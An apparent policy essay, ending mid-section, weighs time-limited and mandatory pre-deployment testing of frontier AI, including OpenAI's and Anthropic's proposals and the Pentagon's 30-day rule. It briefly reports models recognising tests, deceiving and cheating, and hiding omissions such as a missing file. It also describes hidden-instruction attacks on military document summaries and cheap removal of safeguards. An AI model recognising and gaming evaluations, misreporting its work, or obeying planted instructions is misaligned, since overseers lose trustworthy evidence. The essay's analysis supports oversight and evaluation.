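Suppose the time limit is 30 days, each evaluation takes all 30, and CAISI can run two at once. If four companies each submit a model on the same day, CAISI will evaluate two of the models, and the other two companies can release theirs without an evaluation. A company that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

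Khan makes the same objection in general terms. Under OpenAI's plan, the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, and if the regulator were overloaded, "the model ships". She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a 30-day extension would let CAISI evaluate all four models, two of them a month late. She also argues that CAISI would have less trouble paying for computers than hiring experts, whom companies pay more, and building secure computing facilities for classified work.

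One argument for OpenAI's default is that without it, a slow or badly funded agency could block new models indefinitely without finding anything wrong with them. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. But an extension with a fixed end date would serve that aim nearly as well and give testers more time when they needed it.

OpenAI did propose one mandatory check, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government-owned computers unless the systems had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer could sell a model to the public before CAISI had finished evaluating it, but might have to keep it out of government, depending on whether another evaluator's work counted. The requirement would cover the system with its safeguards, not only the underlying model. The 30 days in the Pentagon's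 rule, by contrast, are counted from public release, not from an evaluation.

OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that Congress would override the state laws before all the federal tests are ready, leaving companies with fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now. Congress can override SB 53 in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that would replace it.

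### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework about a week later. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

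One option Anthropic proposed would let a government agency act if the outside evaluator lacked "sufficient" time or access to do the job properly, but Anthropic did not propose a fixed number of days. Other violations would include failing to publish a required report and releasing a model after an assessment found that it carried a significant risk of catastrophe.

A requirement for sufficient evaluation is more flexible than a fixed number of days, and a company couldn't satisfy it by giving testers 20 business days with poor access. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what is sufficient, which could be hard. Apollo Research had less than two weeks to test Claude Opus 4.6 and reached no conclusion. If Apollo had been Anthropic's only evaluator, the agency would have had a strong case that the evaluation was insufficient. But CAISI and UK AISI also tested the model and reported findings,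 so Anthropic could have argued that the evaluation as a whole was sufficient.

The penalties would mostly come after the release. The agency could fine the company or ban it from releasing further covered models until it had corrected the violation. The agency could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. So a company that rushed the testing of one model would risk delaying its next one, which is a real setback for a developer that releases new versions every few weeks.

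Reviews would also lag behind releases. The evaluator would mainly review a risk report that the company publishes at least every six months. Anthropic released three models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, so one review could cover several models that were already on sale. However, Anthropic suggests that reports may need to be more frequent if AI progress speeds up.

The framework includes ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty, though it could use temporary measures in urgent cases. Congress could also forbid it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, so that it could act only on the listed violations. The outside evaluator's judgement would then be very important, and companies would have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. To counter this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators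 and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. It describes its enforcement ideas as a range of options and accepts that lawmakers could start with lighter ones. The framework is therefore less definite than OpenAI's blueprint, but it allows for a government power to stop a release, which the blueprint rules out.

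### Waiting periods before internal use

A rule that delays only public release still lets the developer use the model internally. AI Futures Notes therefore warns against delaying public deployment without also delaying development and internal use. Two proposals from November 2026 would apply the delay inside the company.

Under annawang's plan, a developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, and changing even one weight almost always produces a different code. The auditor could later check that the model in use was the one the developer had registered, without holding a copy of it. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would be 10 calendar days at first and could rise to 90 because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

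The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training of the next checkpoint because a block would lead companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. If a company registered a new one every two days under a 10-day rule, its staff would always use a version 10 to 12 days old. Testers would have five or six versions to examine at any time, though many would differ very little.

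The rule would cover a whole family of models once one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Ten calendar days contain only six to eight business days, which is enough time for automated tests and reading some transcripts but not for a trial with human experts.

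Like any waiting period, this one would end even if testers had found a problem. annawang notes that a rule could instead make the wait last until the developer met some condition, which would turn the waiting period into a gate.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is longer but covers less. A company would have to wait before using a new model to help develop a more capable one, though staff could still use it for other work. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and perhaps much longer later. He mainly wants to slow the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, but the wait would also give testers more time before a flawed model could influence its successor.

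*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect using the same group's model of AI progress as Lifland. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The longer wait is over four times as long but produces only about 3.4 times the delay. Like Lifland's estimates, these figures depend on the model's assumptions, and they measure only the delay, not how much testers would learn from it.

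Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add to Amodei's rule the condition that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes more simply that companies use only publicly released models in their own AI research. Both want outsiders to see what the strongest models can do before companies use them to build the next generation.

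Tying internal use to public release could also pressure companies to shorten testing before release. Under Patel's rule, each day of pre-release testing would delay the start of the 90 days, and so delay the company's own research. A developer that found a flaw late would have one more reason to release the model anyway. Combining the rule with a fixed review period would reduce this pressure. With 30 days of review before release and 90 days of public use, a company would wait at least 120 days before it could use a new model to help build the next one.

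## The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models

A review period gives testers time before a model's release, whereas the US military's 30-day rule starts on the day of release and is meant to speed up adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the rule on 9 January 2026 in a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

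A developer releases a model to the public after judging it fit for ordinary customers. The 30-day rule then leaves the military little time to find out whether the model also works for soldiers and planners, on military networks, with an enemy trying to make it fail.

### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with AI suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The rule requires that deployment within 30 days be possible. It doesn't require the military to deploy every new model in that time, as is commonly reported, and there is no stated penalty for taking longer. Much of the burden falls on suppliers, who may lose contracts if they can't deliver in time.

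The pressure to deploy quickly may be stronger than the rule's wording suggests. Hegseth also wrote that the department must have the latest models "deployed for our warfighters", and he told the AI office to measure "deployment velocity" for seven lead projects and report on it every month. One of the seven is GenAI.mil, the portal military staff use to access commercial models. Officials who must report their speed every month will probably treat 30 days as a target.

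It isn't always clear when the 30 days begin, because Hegseth did not define "public release". OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group in June before opening it more widely. The count would not start for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never made it generally available.

Hegseth's sentence about testing can be read two ways, neither of which cancels any test. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security authorizations, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and other things. The department wants more data sharing and hiring, so he may have meant that it should remove whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test sites. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the earlier items, including testing, are obstacles too.

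A new "Barrier Removal Board" is the more practical threat to testing. It meets monthly under the undersecretary for research and engineering and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth did not specify what evidence the board needs before it waives a test, or whether it must report a waiver to anyone outside the department.

Hegseth therefore set a time limit but no test that a new model must pass. The strategy also has no rule for what happens if tests are still running on day 30. It names two primary criteria for buying models, neither of which is reliability: the 30-day schedule and "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

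### What has happened since January

The best-documented case took far longer than 30 days. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it was bringing ChatGPT to the portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and the military version went live 203 days later, on 31 August. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

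Security took up much of that time. A former defence official who worked on such tests told Nextgov the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The builders also have to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions and anticipate what users will ask for.

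This was a first installation, so a later version of ChatGPT should need much less work. But the case also shows that the military already has one working check: a system can't run on a military network until an official grants an authorization to operate. ChatGPT did not go live for almost seven months, even though the defence secretary was demanding speed.

That gate covers security only. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok have all cleared Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*, this approval concerns the environment and the data it may hold. It doesn't show which model gives more accurate answers.

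Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. Staff use them for planning, logistics and paperwork, and the department tests other tools for operations. Unlike an error in a travel form, an error in a supply plan may cause harm. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the portal's weekly total in September. If each of 2 million users made ten requests a week and the model made a serious error once in 100,000 requests, there would be 200 serious errors every week.

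Claude is missing from the portal because of a dispute over contract terms. According to Vincent, Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use them for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August, a federal judge ruled that these actions were illegal. The department was willing to do without one leading developer's newest models for months, so it doesn't treat having the latest model as essential.

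### The June memorandum and the weapons directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader order on military and intelligence use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is separate from the executive order on pre-release reviews that he signed three days earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

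The memorandum partly supports that description. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff would no longer lag behind the public. The 30-day figure does not appear in it. The memorandum also requires "rigorous" testing, and it gave Pentagon and intelligence leaders the same 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A computing plan due a month earlier was to include a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

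Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers, because the version they examined stays in place. But developers often repair weak safeguards within days of release, and a military copy may have to wait for officials to approve the repair. Faults that testers miss could therefore last longer on military systems than in the commercial version.

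Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. According to the contract wording OpenAI published for its Pentagon agreement, the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous testing before deployment to ensure that it works as intended in realistic environments.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later that a hurried revision might leave less time for testing. He was especially concerned that a foreign adversary could trick a hastily fielded system into killing friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent this, and his questions covered both weapons that fire and software that recommends targets.

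In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that an AI tool's users and their commanders are responsible for using it lawfully. That is a sound rule for assigning blame, but operators can only take responsibility sensibly if someone has measured how the tool fails and told them.

The revision was due on 3 September. It was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies.

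### What military testing is meant to establish

Military engineers usually distinguish developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. A radio can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing if soldiers can't work its buttons while wearing gloves.

For an AI model, realistic conditions include the real task and real users. Suppose a model extracts map coordinates from field reports and a watch officer checks its work. The old version gets 1% of coordinates wrong, and the officer catches 80% of the errors because they look odd. Out of 1,000 coordinates, an average of 10 are wrong and 2 of those get past the officer. The new version gets only 0.5% wrong, but the officer catches just 30% of the errors, because they look more plausible and the officer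 has learned to trust the model. Now 5 are wrong and 3.5 get past. A test of the model alone would show that the error rate had halved, but it could not show that more errors now get past the officer.

Operational testing also includes attacks. An enemy who expects a model to read captured documents can hide an instruction in one, such as an instruction to leave a certain unit out of its summary. Testers therefore act as the enemy would. They also cut the network connection or feed the system false data to see whether staff notice.

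The model is also only one part of a larger system. It may return a correct coordinate in a format that the mapping software misreads, or answer too slowly for a crew under fire. If it can act as an agent, its network permissions matter as much as its knowledge. Each new version can change how these parts interact.

### What Congress requires

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. The main testing statute, section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, bars a covered major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production, the first small batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The director of operational test and evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, must approve the test plan. The supplier's employees generally can't take part in running the tests.

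This requirement is binding, but it applies to few AI models. A chatbot that the department rents through the cloud isn't normally a major weapons programme. If a contractor builds a model into a new missile, the missile has to meet the requirement before it moves to full production, but not again for each later software update. A supplier could therefore replace the model many times without another test under this section.

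Congress added several duties in the defence authorization act that became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises them, and the table lists those most closely related to testing.

| Section | What it requires | Effect on testing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1507 | No elimination of certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress | Protects some of the people who attack systems in operational tests |
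| 1512 | A security policy for all the department's AI, covering risks such as jailbreaks and tampering with training data | Requires a policy, with no set test for each model |
| 1521 | Mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services | Pushes security reviews to finish sooner |
| 1533 | A team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including test procedures | Could become the basis for a gate |

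Section 1533 comes closest to a general testing duty, but it takes effect slowly. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists deadlines of June 2026 for forming the team and June 2027 for the framework. The department then has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A model that reaches the military in January 2027 could be out of use before the framework exists.

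The directive on autonomous weapons isn't a statute, so its testing rule lacks this protection. The defence secretary can waive the directive, but Section 1061 of the same act requires the secretary to notify Congress of any waivers, according to the text in AGORA.

Legally required testing also depends on having staff to do it. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support, but the office kept its legal duties. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said that an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

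The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, approved on 10 June, would expand the same office's duties. It would write the directive's review process into law and have the office ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not enacted either version by early December. If the Senate's text became law and the budget cut went through, the office would have much more to test with a third of the money.

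### Thirty days as a calendar

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days. Hegseth did not say how to divide them, so the schedule below is only an illustration. It assumes a new version of a model that already runs on the military's network.

| Business days | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Installation | Copy the model into the secure environment and confirm which version it is |
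| 4–9 | Security authorization | Look for ways in and out, repair them, get an official's approval |
| 8–11 | Integration | Connect data, user permissions and other software |
| 12–17 | Testing | Try real tasks with real users, including under attack |
| 18–19 | Decision | Read the results and decide |
| 20–21 | Training | Tell users what has changed and switch the model on |

User testing gets six business days. It comes late because users need a secure, connected system to test, so it loses time whenever an earlier stage overruns. Suppose the NSA finds that a hidden instruction can make the model reveal another user's files, and the repair takes five extra days. If the model must still go live on day 21, one day is left for user testing.

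Frequent releases add to the load. Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, or 49 days. The average number of models in the process equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there, a relationship known as Little's law:

L = (4/49) × 30 ≈ 2.4

So two or three versions from that one supplier would be in the process at any time, and when a version went live on day 30, there would usually be two newer versions already.

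At this pace, a new version arrives about every nine business days and needs six days of user testing, so a single team could just about keep up with one supplier. With two suppliers releasing at the same rate, the team would have 12 days of work every nine business days, and the backlog would grow until someone cut the tests or hired more testers.

The department could skip some versions. If it took every second Gemini model, only about one would be in the process at a time, and staff would have a few weeks to learn each one before the next arrived. Skipping versions seems compatible with Hegseth's order because he required a schedule that "enables" quick deployment. Screening new versions for large changes would help the department decide which to skip.

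The Pentagon could also start work before a model's public release. Nothing in the strategy prevents suppliers from handing over a nearly final version early, and several already do this for CAISI. If the military received the model 20 business days before release, it could finish most of the installation and security work by release day and spend most of the 30 days on operational tests. Testers would still have to repeat some checks on the final version. The Pentagon has the bargaining power to ask for early access because fast delivery is a primary criterion for winning contracts.

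### What earlier tests can supply

The military doesn't need to repeat every test that others have run. CAISI's classified tests use model versions with few safeguards, which are closer to a military configuration than the versions used in most outside tests. If earlier tests show that a model tends to exceed its instructions, a commander can limit its permissions without waiting for another study.

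The military can also use system cards to decide what to test. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes fails to report a missing file, so a logistics staff might receive a supply plan that looks complete but omits a depot. OpenAI added instructions to Codex to reduce this problem, but a separate military system may lack them. Testers who had read the system card could spend an afternoon removing a file and checking whether the model reported it.

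But the military version can differ from the one others tested. A defence official told Nextgov that the department's version is built to be separate from the commercial model. Hegseth also wants models without usage rules that limit lawful military work. If a supplier makes the model refuse less to meet that demand, the commercial model's jailbreak scores no longer apply to the version the military receives.

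Neither CAISI nor the developer can supply results from military users doing military work, because the users, data and connected software are inside the department. Some outside findings also arrive too late for a 30-day process, such as the reviews METR has published weeks after a release.

### The case for speed and its critics

Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wants to put new tools in operators' hands, hear from them within days and send updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He accepts that this carries risk, but wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's top AI officer made a similar point in September about calls to slow AI development, telling Graham that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

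The department told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. This comparison is the department's own and doesn't cover the quality of the order. It is also evidence for having AI at all, while the 30-day rule concerns the smaller gain from having the newest version a few weeks sooner.

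A better argument for quick updates is that waiting carries safety risks too. While testers examine a new model, staff keep using the old one, which may be worse. GPT-6 Astra, for example, resisted OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A military that spent three months testing Astra before replacing Sol would have relied on Sol's weaker safeguards during that time. But this argument holds only if the new version is better in the ways that matter for the job, and finding that out requires testing.

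Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, rejects the arms-race argument. She and Sarah Myers West made their case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), before Hegseth's order. They point out that engineers of nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems work to risk thresholds that society has accepted. In their view, AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced this approach with vaguer methods, and talk of an arms race has lowered the standard further. They want general-purpose models in defence systems to meet the established thresholds.

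The number of days in the 30-day rule matters less than the lack of a standard for acceptable failure rates. If the Pentagon named the failure rate it would accept for each use, testers could calculate how long they needed. Running 100 eight-hour tests at a time, day and night, they could complete 1,800 runs in six days. If none failed, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 600. That might be enough for a tool that drafts memos, but it is far too weak for one that helps choose targets.

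Khlaaf's standard is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a reactor, because a chatbot has thousands of uses instead of one. Holding every use to the strictest threshold would keep staff from using a chatbot even for travel forms. Her argument is much stronger for weapons and for software that recommends targets, where the use is specific and mistakes can kill people.

### Continuous benchmarking

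The Federation of American Scientists has proposed continuous benchmarking, which could make regular testing compatible with frequent updates. Testers would keep a standing set of tests and rerun it as models change, instead of designing a new evaluation for each model. For the military, the set could consist of several hundred real staff tasks with answers that experts have already agreed on.

Suppose the set has 500 tasks, 100 of them in logistics. The new model gets 94% right overall, up from the old model's 92%, but in logistics the score falls from 95% to 85%. A drop of ten tasks in 100 is probably too large to be chance, so the department could give the new model to its other staff and keep logistics staff on the old one. With only 20 logistics tasks, the same drop would be from 19 correct answers to 17, which could easily be chance.

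Testers would finish most of the work before a new model arrived, so they could have the first results within a day or two. The tasks would also stay out of training data as long as suppliers never saw them, and keeping them from suppliers is easier for the military than for people who run public benchmarks. Continuing the tests after deployment would show whether a change to the surrounding software had made the model worse.

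A benchmark of this kind can't measure how an officer's trust in the model changes, and it will miss any attack that nobody has written into it. A model might also recognise the tests. Someone would still have to decide beforehand how large a drop in score should stop an update. Otherwise, officials under pressure to show "deployment velocity" could explain away each bad score.

### The rule for civilian agencies

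The rule for civilian agencies is nearly the opposite. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, also tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it requires them to test a system before using it for "high-impact" purposes, meaning those where the system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the results expected in real use. If an agency can't examine the model directly, it must test it by sending it requests and checking the answers.

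This requirement doesn't set a number of days for testing. By default, the agency doesn't use the system until the tests are finished. The weakness is that the agency judges its own tests, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirement in writing for a particular use. However, the officer must report waivers to the budget office, which Hegseth did not require of the Barrier Removal Board.

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The legal definition of those systems leaves out routine administration such as payroll, so M-25-21 may still apply to some office work on GenAI.mil, but it mostly won't apply to planning and operations. A civilian agency has to test a model before using it to decide who gets disability benefits, while a military staff would have no equivalent duty before using the same model to estimate how much ammunition a unit needs.

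The civilian rule was apparently still in force in June 2026, because the White House cited it as a model in NSPM-11. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems and told them to make it as consistent as possible with civilian guidance such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the new policy kept the requirement to test high-impact uses before deployment, the Pentagon would have a testing requirement alongside its 30-day rule.

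## The argument for mandatory gates, premise by premise

US civilian agencies have to test an AI system before they rely on it for high-impact decisions. Supporters of mandatory gates want similar rules in more places. A law or standing order would require the tests, and the model would stay out of use until it passed. Their argument has five premises:

1. Tests before deployment find dangers that matter.
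2. More testing time would find enough further dangers to be worth having.
3. Developers and military commanders under schedule pressure won't reliably take that time unless someone makes them.
4. The harm a gate prevents is greater than the cost of the delay.
5. Whoever controls the gate would be competent, adequately staffed and fair.

A premise can be true in one setting and false in another, because software that recommends targets carries very different risks from a chatbot that drafts memos. A gate can also come before internal use, before public release, or before one particular use of a model that is already on sale.

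### Whether tests find the dangers

Testers have found serious dangers early enough for companies to act on them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale after seeing how well it could hack. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited the model as proof that AI had become a matter of "global and national strategic consequence".

Stoica (2026) objects in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that nobody can determine the risks of a general-purpose system in advance. Regulators would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that didn't exist when they approved the model. He argues that society holds people responsible for what they do and doesn't lock them up for being capable of crime. He would rely mainly on independent assessors who watch AI systems in use. Stoica is a computer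 scientist at Berkeley and also executive chairman of three technology companies, which gives him a commercial interest in the outcome.

Some harms do build up too slowly for any test before release to catch. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the example of emotional dependence on a companion chatbot, which grows over months and wouldn't show up in checks of individual answers. But the paper also cites evidence against relying on later monitoring: only 9% of the AI medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

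Stoica's comparison with people supports some gates too. Surgeons need a licence before they can operate, and they remain liable for their work afterwards. Stoica accepts testing before deployment as a baseline, so he disagrees with supporters of gates mainly about how much to rely on it.

Testers don't need to foresee every use of a model to find a danger. If it breaks into a well-protected network once, they know it has that ability, whatever customers later ask it to do. A clean result proves much less, particularly because models often recognise tests. A gate can therefore reasonably hold back a model that fails, but nobody should treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

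Tests are most informative when the use is narrow. Testers of targeting software know the task, the operators and the network, and they can imitate an enemy's tricks. Testers of a model meant for public release know far less about who will use it and how. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can also change the model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that removing a model's safeguards by further training can cost as little as $200. Testers of a downloadable model should therefore measure what it can do without its safeguards.

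### What more time would add

Even a good test may find nearly everything in its first week. Nobody has established how quickly new findings decline when testing frontier models, so the evidence for longer testing comes from particular cases. Apollo Research could not judge Claude Opus 4.6 without new experiments that would have taken significant time. Drugs rushed to approval to meet a deadline were probably somewhat less safe, which is indirect evidence that more time helps.

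METR, however, needed only about two weeks to establish that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far below the level that would worry it. Another month of testing would probably not have changed that conclusion.

Extra testing time is most useful when the first results leave the release decision open. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and another week of work would catch such a flaw 60% of the time. They then have a 6% chance of finding one that week. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 10% to about 4%. Suppose instead that the model recognises many of the tests, so the extra week would catch a flaw only 20% of the time. The chance of finding one drops to 2%, and a clean result still leaves a risk of about 8%.

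A rule that only adds days of testing may achieve little. It is easier to defend a rule that specifies the evidence required for release, because testers can stop as soon as the results are clear, however long that takes. Such a rule needs an acceptable failure rate, and developers and governments have not agreed on one for public releases.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

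That may be right, but it supports slowing development rather than reviewing each finished model for longer. Four weeks of testing can reveal that a model cheats, but researchers may need much longer to learn how to train one that doesn't.

### Whether anyone would wait without a rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have said that companies should not be left to manage these risks alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

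In theory, a gate should also make companies test more. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. A company might be willing to launch when it is 80% sure that its product is safe. If the regulator requires 95%, the company has to run more tests to get approval. Carpenter also led the studies of FDA deadlines.

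Carpenter and Ezell describe a second incentive. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants the regulator to think well of it when its next drug comes up for approval. This should be at least as true of AI companies, whose models can lose their lead within weeks.

The obvious objection is that some developers have waited without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, as Eadicicco reported. These decisions show that companies sometimes wait, but not that they will wait when they are behind, short of money or about to lose a major customer. Mowshowitz adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic to do the right or wrong thing in ways that outsiders can't easily see, so even its good decisions are hard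 to interpret.

The more companies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will wait for testing. Suppose five developers each have a model that needs more testing, and each has an 80% chance of waiting. If they decide independently, the chance that all five wait is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, they watch one another, and one early release makes it harder for the rest to hold back. They can't always agree to wait, because some forms of coordination that would slow development are legally difficult without government support, as Amodei points out.

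Liability is another way to encourage caution without a gate. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to test properly. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it isn't enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its worth than one costing exactly its worth.

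Commanders have different incentives, and there is less evidence about how they respond. The Department of War strategy of January 2026 requires officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and it bases future funding mainly on measures of use and effect on missions. A commander who holds back a tool for more tests will therefore do worse on some of those measures. ChatGPT needed a compulsory security authorization to join GenAI.mil, so its slow arrival there doesn't show that commanders would wait without being required to.

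### What delay costs

Let p be the amount by which extra testing reduces the chance of a disaster, H the harm it would cause, n the number of days of delay and c the cost per day. The delay is worthwhile if

pH > cn

Suppose a ten-day delay costs a developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $100 million in total. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the extra tests have to reduce its chance by more than one percentage point. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $200 billion, the tests would only have to reduce the chance by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, and H, the cost of the disaster, is one executive's estimate. The formula can't settle the argument, but it shows why people who take disasters of that size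 seriously will accept long delays for modest evidence.

The harm from delay is also easy to overstate. Customers keep using the previous model while they wait, so they miss only the new model's advantages over it. When Google released Neon three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon, those advantages were a small gain in ability and a lower price.

The old model may be less safe, however. If attackers made 10,000 attempts a day and succeeded as often as in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, about 4,100 attempts would get past GPT-5.6 Sol and 850 past GPT-6 Astra. Each day of delay would mean 3,250 more successful jailbreaks. But Astra is much better at hacking, so each successful jailbreak of Astra could do more damage. Whether delay makes the public safer depends on which effect is larger, and testers can't estimate that without testing both models.

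The Pentagon considers slowness a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and Hegseth told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The strongest argument for this view is that soldiers could die because an older model missed a drone that a newer model, still in testing, would have caught.

Supporters of gates reply that a commander can withdraw a faulty model but not a missile it helped to aim. This is true, but the deaths of soldiers caused by delay are also irreversible, so irreversibility doesn't settle the question on its own. A better reply is that copies of a widely used model share its flaws, so a thousand of them can all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas a thousand soldiers make different ones. An enemy who discovers such a flaw in peacetime can wait to exploit it until a war.

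Using a familiar model for a few more weeks will seldom lead to deaths in peacetime, but it might during a war, so a gate for military use should have an emergency exception. This risk justifies letting a named official waive a test for a particular operation, but it doesn't justify running the whole department on wartime rules permanently.

Delay may also help rival countries. Stoica warns that rules which slow American developers could give other countries the lead without making AI safer anywhere. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This answer is convincing for a review that lasts a few weeks, but less so if a series of reviews each delay the next model, or if the lead shrinks.

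### Who would control the gate

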